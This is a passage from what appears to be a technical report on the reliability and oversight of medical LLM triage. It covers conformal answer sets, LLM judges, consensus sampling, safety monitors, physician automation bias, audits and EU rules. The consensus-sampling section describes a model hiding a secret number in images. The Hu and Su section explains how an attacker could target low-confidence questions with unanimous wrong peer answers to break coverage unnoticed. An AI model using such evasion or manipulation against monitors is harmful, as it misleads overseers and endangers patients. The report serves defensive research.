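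Suppose M is 2 and there are ten samples. If seven give B and three give C, the set contains B and C. If all ten give B, the ranking contains only B and the warning, so the set includes both. The set therefore includes the warning whenever the samples are unanimous, whether their answer is right or wrong. If M is 1, the set never includes the warning.

Both situations occurred in the tests, which had a 90% target. On MMLU, M was 2, and GPT-4.1's sets carried the warning on 88.6% of questions, although its most frequent answer was right on 79.8%. On GSM8K, M was 1, so the 4.4% of answers that were wrong carried no warning. The guarantee held in both tests, but a hospital that escalated every case with a warning would refer almost all of its patients or none. Mouzouni acknowledges that the guarantee is weak for individual cases when M is above 1.

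Mouzouni also proves that the guarantee still holds with early stopping if the calibration cases use the same stopping rule as new cases and the rule does not depend on the right answers. Wang and colleagues' policy does not meet the second condition, because its stopping thresholds depend on the right answers to the calibration questions. An operator could avoid the problem by setting the stopping rule on one group of labeled cases and calibrating the answer sets on another.

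### Using a model as the judge

A model can also judge answers to decide which ones need review. Mouzouni tested GPT-4.1 as the judge. It scored one answer at a time, without seeing the correct answer, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as approval.

| Model that answered | Task | Answers approved | Answers that were right | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GSM8K | 98.6% | 93.6% | 94% |
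| GPT-4.1 | Programming | 91.5% | 64.6% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | MMLU | 96.2% | 78.8% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | Movie recommendations | 73.6% | 75.2% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | MMLU | 83.4% | 72.2% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | MMLU | 76.6% | 66.6% | 38% |

Across all the tests, the judge approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers. The 94% comes from only 32 wrong answers on GSM8K, but the pattern was similar on larger samples. In the programming test, the judge could not run the code, and it approved most programs that failed.

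On movie recommendations, the judge's verdicts were correct on only 60% of the questions. It rejected many right answers and approved many wrong ones, but the share it approved was almost the same as the share that were right, so comparing only the totals would make it look accurate. Asking it up to 20 times and taking the majority verdict changed the approval rate only from 73.6% to 72.8%, so repeating the check added little.

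On MMLU, GPT-4.1 approved 86% of its own wrong answers but 38% of those from the weaker GPT-4.1-nano. It probably caught more of the smaller model's mistakes because it could answer those questions correctly. A judge is therefore least useful when it has the same gaps in knowledge as the model that answered, and the same is true of second models used to detect errors. GPT-4.1 is an older model and Mouzouni's main test used one call per answer, so current judges may approve fewer errors. A hospital would still need to test its own judge on answers known to be wrong.

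### Abstaining when models overlap too little

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, address dangers that nobody can reliably detect by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an image. Their method compares the probabilities that several models assign to the same output and returns it only if enough of the models could plausibly have produced it.

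Suppose an operator has three models and assumes that at least two are safe. The system picks a model at random, draws an output from it and calculates the probability that each of the three would produce that output. It returns the output with a chance equal to the average of the two lowest probabilities divided by the average of all three. If the probabilities are 10%, 8% and 6%, this chance is 87.5%. If a compromised model gives the output a probability of 90% and the others give it 0.1% each, the chance is about 0.3%. If the system rejects an output, it tries again, and it abstains after R failed attempts.

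Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the two safest models. If each of those two models produces an unsafe output once in a million attempts and R is 10, the system's risk is at most one in 100,000. The operator need not know which models are safe or define what counts as unsafe.

How often the system abstains depends on the overlap between the two safe models, which is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. The overlap is 1 if the models behave identically and 0 if they never produce the same output. With an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for ten attempts and 4% for thirty. Allowing more attempts makes abstention rarer but weakens the limit on risk.

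One test used 30 prompts and three sources of images, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. The two ordinary sources were the same image model, so their overlap was as large as possible. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%.

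Different models may overlap very little when they write long text, because even two good answers rarely use the same words. The system would then abstain almost every time. Overlap is much larger when models choose among a few fixed answers, such as four levels of urgency.

The method also assumes that enough of the models are safe, which Kalai and colleagues say is not justified by default. It protects against one bad model among several good ones, but not against a mistake that all the models make. If all three models gave the asthma patient the unsafe advice 90% of the time, their outputs would overlap heavily and the system would probably return that advice. The proven limit on the chance of unsafe advice would be R times 90%, which is too high to be useful.

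### When social pressure breaks the guarantee

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, object that a conformal guarantee can fail when models read one another's answers. If an operator calibrates a model while it answers alone and then uses it in a group, the model gives the answers different probabilities even though the questions are the same.

In the paper's illustration, an answer needs a probability of at least 42% to enter the set. When the model works alone, it assigns the right answer a probability of 55%. After its peers endorse a wrong answer, it assigns 25% to the right answer and 70% to the wrong one. The set then contains only the wrong answer, so the system acts on it.

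Hu and Su calibrated four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions that the models answered alone. They then had the models read invented conversations in which every peer gave the same wrong answer. Coverage, the share of answer sets that contained the right answer, fell from 90% to 74%. It did not fall when the peers disagreed with one another.

The damage was worse on questions where the models already had little confidence. The researchers averaged the four models' probabilities to form one system. On the tenth of questions where the right answer had only just qualified for the set, coverage fell from 87% to 47%. An attacker could identify vulnerable questions from the system's confidence, without knowing the answers. Attacking only the 10% of questions with the lowest confidence cut coverage on them from 92% to 52%. Overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, so a hospital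 that monitored the overall figure might not notice.

Hu and Su also rebuilt the rule that Wang and colleagues use to act or escalate. They looked at the questions on which peer pressure changed the system's leading answer from right to wrong, typically 64 per run. The combined system acted on the wrong answer in 12% of these cases, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5-32B tested alone.

A standard correction for conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. This correction does not help here because the questions have not changed. Calibrating the system under the same peer pressure restored 90% coverage, but mainly by making the prediction sets larger. The system then acted on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when it was calibrated and used without pressure.

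This objection applies only partly to Wang and colleagues' system. They calibrated each later round of the debate on answers the models gave after reading one another, so their thresholds already reflect ordinary peer influence. Hu and Su calibrated on answers the models gave alone, so their results apply most directly to operators who calibrate models separately and then connect them. A debate calibrated as a whole could still fail if an attacker, or an operator who replaces one of the models, changes what the others read. Wang and colleagues say that their guarantee requires an unchanged debate and does not hold separately for each subgroup of questions. Hu and Su agree that conformal prediction works when its assumption holds, but argue that nothing in a system of several models enforces that assumption.

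Hu and Su tested mostly small models with invented peers, and they did not attack a system in use. The effect varied widely between models. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage fell to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B but stayed at 90% for Gemma-2-9B. Coverage fell to 63% even for Qwen2.5-32B, which was the most confident model before it saw any peers. Operators can measure in advance how often a model gives up a right answer to match unanimous peers, and this rate predicted the model's loss of coverage fairly well.

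Hu and Su advise that, until better defenses exist, operators should not let a system act on single-answer sets if other agents' answers can influence its models. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, every case would then go to a person, and safety would depend on whether that person catches the error.

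## Evidence from people checking outputs and from systems in use

People who review referred cases do not always catch the errors in them. In recent experiments, physicians often accepted wrong advice from language models, especially when a citation seemed to support it. Reviewers who see only referred cases also never see the errors on which all the samples agreed, so operators have to look for those errors separately.

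### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error it causes. A clinician makes an error of commission by approving the triage assistant's advice to the asthma patient, and an error of omission by never looking at the case because the assistant raised no alarm.

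*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

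The physicians who could consult the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect of reading the wrong advice was probably larger. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but the training clearly did not prevent the drop in scores.

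In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied a model's own mistakes instead of inserted ones. They had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a system that retrieves medical texts and cites them. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

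In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of these. Before deciding, each physician had rated whether CORA's citations supported its answer. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support, and in 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one citation supported CORA.

These numbers are small, and a physician already leaning toward CORA's answer may have rated its citations more generously. Trusting the citations was also reasonable on average, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others. People find it hard to resist a usually reliable signal when it is wrong, and a display showing that every sample agreed could mislead them in the same way.

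A run of correct answers can also lead people to trust a system before it makes an error. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A system that is wrong on 2% of unanimous answers would give its reviewers much longer runs of correct answers, which might make them less watchful.

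Some studies report far lower rates, partly because they divide by a different total. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found harm from adopting a wrong prediction in 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, or 0.2%. The prediction was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so harm occurred in 10% of the cases where it was possible. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue. AI advice led them from a right judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%) and from wrong to right in 29. Time pressure did not make changes from right to wrong more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Neither study tested advice from a chatbot.

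These experiments show how people respond to wrong advice that looks sound, and a self-consistent error also looks sound to a reviewer. None of them tested whether the model would have repeated its error if sampled again.

### Explanations, confidence displays and second looks

Showing a model's reasoning might help a reviewer find the flaw in it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases, with GPT-4's errors left in the advice. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working alone, while the other two formats produced no significant gain.

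| Format of the advice | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation was right or wrong. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find errors, which is true compared with the list of five but not compared with a bare diagnosis. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the step-by-step advice and 30.6% of the bare diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning therefore seems to have improved on the bare diagnosis mainly because radiologists were more willing to follow correct advice, and because GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned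 step by step.

The result for lists is a reason for caution about systems that show the reviewer a conformal answer set. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete and discourage physicians from considering anything else. Their lists were not conformal sets, however, and conformal sets might work differently if they were short and usually contained the right answer.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. Explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

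A confidence display did better in one randomized trial. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional ChatGPT-5.1 advice, three of them with inserted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and a traffic light that rated each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the control group, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which helped.

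According to Veeva's registry entry for the trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 rated each recommendation, and the traffic light used their average. The test was favorable because the researchers had written the errors, and three capable models had a fair chance of recognizing them. A mistake that the advising model makes every time would probably get a good rating from that model, and from the others if they make it too.

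Displaying a model's confidence can also do harm if the number does not track accuracy. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* tested a language model that predicted a complication of bleeding around the brain. The model's stated confidence averaged about 74% when it was right and 73% when it was wrong, and about a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong. In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, clinicians overrode only 1.7% of predictions shown with 90% to 99% confidence. Such deference is desirable if the confidence reflects accuracy, but clinicians might defer just as readily to the triage assistant's 97%, which does not reflect accuracy.

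Another precaution is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. Answering first may also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians much less if they came after the physicians had formed a hypothesis.

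### Records of systems in use

Physicians may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of PreA, a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from those of physicians who did not, and it did little better than chance. This is evidence that physicians did not copy PreA's output wholesale, but it is weak evidence about how they handled rare errors, because the comparison covered the notes as a whole rather than only the cases in which PreA was wrong.

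Neither this trial nor the experiments above traced a harmful error to a rule that stops sampling once answers agree. Records would rarely show such a cause. Someone must first notice that the advice was wrong, and a reviewer who accepted it has no reason to report it. Even if someone reported the error, the report would describe the advice and what happened to the patient, not the number of samples. A hospital that buys answers from a provider may not know that the provider sampled repeatedly.

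Even an investigator with the full log would struggle to identify the cause of a wrong answer. Four matching votes could mean that the system stopped too early, or that the model would have given the same wrong answer a hundred times. To tell which, the investigator would have to rerun the same model with the same prompt and settings, but the provider may have replaced it since. A lack of incident reports is therefore weak evidence that these errors are rare.

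### Treating stable answers as well supported

Users who have no record of a model's errors may rely instead on how stable its answers are. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, by an engineer who wants to use language models in work such as aerospace design, proposes a two-step procedure. The user first turns web search off and asks a simple, checkable question about the topic. If the model can't answer it, the user should not rely on the model for that topic. Otherwise, the user turns search on, asks the real question several times in separate conversations, and trusts the answers more if they vary less.

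The engineer tested this by asking four models for the total playing time in a season of each of eight sports leagues. Each model answered five times per league in each of two runs. The engineer measured stability as one minus the ratio of the five answers' standard deviation to their mean. This measure accounted for 94% of the variation in accuracy across the 64 sets of answers, while the models' stated confidence did not correlate with accuracy.

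The formula cannot detect an error that all the answers share. If the true figure is 1,000 hours and the model answers 1,300 five times, the stability is 100% and the accuracy 70%. In the test, four of the five results farthest from the overall trend were milder cases of this, with answers more consistent than accurate. In some of them, the model lacked the number of games the league had played and guessed too high each time. The engineer calls this kind of failure dangerous. The first step of the procedure can exclude topics on which a model has no information, but the asthma advice came from a model that could have answered simple questions about asthma.

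The engineer also says that four repeats instead of five might have missed the wrong answers that showed one model to be unreliable. The Beta rule stops at four. In the medical licensing test described earlier, more than one in eight unanimous answers were wrong.

### Auditing the answers that raise no alarm

Suppose the triage assistant advises 10,000 patients. Its samples agree in 9,000 cases, of which 2% (180) are wrong, and disagree in 1,000 cases, of which 20% (200) are wrong. The hospital sends only the 1,000 split cases to clinicians, who can catch at most 200 errors and never see the other 180.

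The hospital's records could also suggest that the model had improved when it had become worse. If a new version made half as many errors on split cases and twice as many on unanimous ones, the review would show fewer errors even though the total rose from 380 to 460.

A random audit fixes this by giving every unanimous answer a known chance of review. If a share p of these answers is wrong, n random checks find at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For example, if 2% are wrong, 149 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If n checks find no errors, the same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 3/n at 95% confidence.

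| Random checks | Chance of finding an error if 2% are wrong | Upper limit on the error rate if none is found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 5.8% |
| 149 | 95% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |

A few errors give only a rough estimate of the error rate. Three errors in 300 checks suggest a rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 2.6%. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) makes this distinction for any system that accepts some cases and withholds others. A rule based on the observed error rate among accepted cases offers no guarantee, but one based on an upper limit for that rate can. Fifty checks without an error are therefore too few for a hospital that tolerates a 2% error rate.

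These calculations assume that the auditors recognize every error, which the experiments on automation bias make doubtful. If they overlook 40% of the wrong answers, 149 checks have only an 83% chance of finding one, and it takes 249 to reach 95%. Auditors should judge each case before they see the assistant's advice, and a second expert should settle disagreements. The hospital should also fix the number of checks in advance, because looking at the results after every case and stopping when they seem good enough has the same flaw as the Beta rule.

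Random checks are an inefficient way to find rare, dangerous errors. If one unanimous answer in 1,000 sends an emergency patient home, reviewers need to check 2,995 unanimous answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such error. The hospital can instead add invented or past cases with known answers to the live queue, including attacks like the asthma patient's, and keep them out of patients' records. If some of these cases contain deliberately wrong advice, they also test whether reviewers are still paying attention. The test cases can show which errors the system makes, but not how often patients encounter them, because the hospital chooses which cases to include.

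To find premature stops, the system can take a fresh vote on a random share of cases after it has answered, and compare the result with the answer it sent. Suppose the model gives the right answer 60% of the time but the first four samples were all wrong. A fresh vote of 25 samples would expose the mistake about 85% of the time. Doing this for 2% of patients adds half a sample per patient on average. If the system cuts a chain of reasoning short, the check should let that chain finish rather than take a fresh vote. The check can't replace the expert audit, because it misses errors the model makes again.

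Later outcomes provide another check. A hospital could list the patients the assistant told to wait who were in intensive care two days later. This finds serious errors without expert review of every case, but it misses patients who recovered despite bad advice, ignored it or went to a different hospital. A bad outcome also doesn't prove that the advice was wrong given what the patient had reported.

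All of these checks depend on what the system stores. For each case, it should keep every sampled answer in order, the vote count when it stopped, the stopping threshold, the model version and the prompt. It should also record what the reviewer saw and decided. With that record, the hospital could calculate separate error rates for unanimous and split votes, and replace the 97% with a figure from its own patients.

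### Monitors that check each output as it appears

An audit finds errors after patients have received the advice. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that can interrupt a model while it is still writing. A second model, called a verifier, scores each step of the output, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. The system can then stop, use a stronger verifier or call a person.

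The threshold comes from conformal risk control, a method related to conformal prediction that limits the average rate of a chosen kind of error. To limit false alarms, the operator tries different thresholds on n outputs known to be right, counts the number k that trigger an alarm at each threshold, and picks the highest threshold at which (k + 1)/(n + 1) stays within the limit. With 199 right outputs and a limit of 5%, up to nine may trigger an alarm, because (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) is 5%. As with conformal prediction, the guarantee holds only on average and for cases similar to those used to set the threshold. A stricter version holds with a chosen confidence but usually needs more labeled cases.

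Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on solutions to competition mathematics problems. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, reports that with false alarms limited to 20%, the monitor caught about 75% of the wrong solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems. In 1,000 solutions, the monitor would catch about 75 of the 100 errors, miss about 25 and raise up to 180 false alarms.

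The choice of verifier matters more than the choice of threshold. At a false alarm rate near 30%, monitors that used a separate verifier caught more than 90% of the errors in solutions from the weaker Mistral-7B. Monitors that used the model's own token probabilities caught about half, and would probably do worse on self-consistent errors.

A limit on false alarms also does not limit missed errors, since a monitor that never raises an alarm would meet it. Schirmer and colleagues show that the same method can limit misses if the operator calibrates it on wrong outputs. A 5% limit requires at least 19 wrong outputs. If 2% of unanimous answers are wrong, an audit would have to check about 950 unanimous answers to find 19 wrong ones. Tightening the limit on misses also produces more false alarms, which in the tests were more frequent for the more accurate model.

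A system can meet an error limit on average and still exceed it on the hardest cases. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) tested systems that watch gallbladder surgery and confirm when the surgeon has exposed the anatomy well enough to cut safely. With a 10% limit on false confirmations, standard calibration kept the overall rate between 9.9% and 10.1%, but the rate was 17% to 21% on videos that experts disagreed about. Counting errors on those videos five or eleven times as heavily barely helped. A rule that certified the risk separately for disputed videos and other groups kept every rate below 6%. However, one system then gave timely confirmation for only 10.7% of adequate views, compared with 33.2% when the rule certified only the overall risk.

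### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but this requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026 and now in force, amended the Act. Under the amended schedule, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, last updated October 2026). The National Law Review lists medical devices in the second group, so the date for a triage assistant depends on how the law classifies it.

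*Article 14* of the Act, in its 2024 wording, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for unexpected performance and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output. Awareness may not achieve much, since the physicians who followed inserted errors had just completed 20 hours of training in evaluating AI output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias.

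Articles 72 and 73 cover post-market monitoring (tracking a system's performance in use) and the reporting of serious incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date of these duties for providers of AI in one group of regulated products. The Parliament's timeline gives a date two years later for product rules in general, so a provider should confirm the start date in the regulation itself. Detailed technical guidance is also scarce. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

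Incident reports cover only errors that someone has noticed. A provider could find unnoticed errors if its monitoring plan included random checks of unanimous answers, but it would need hospitals to share the correct diagnoses, which it cannot learn from its own logs.
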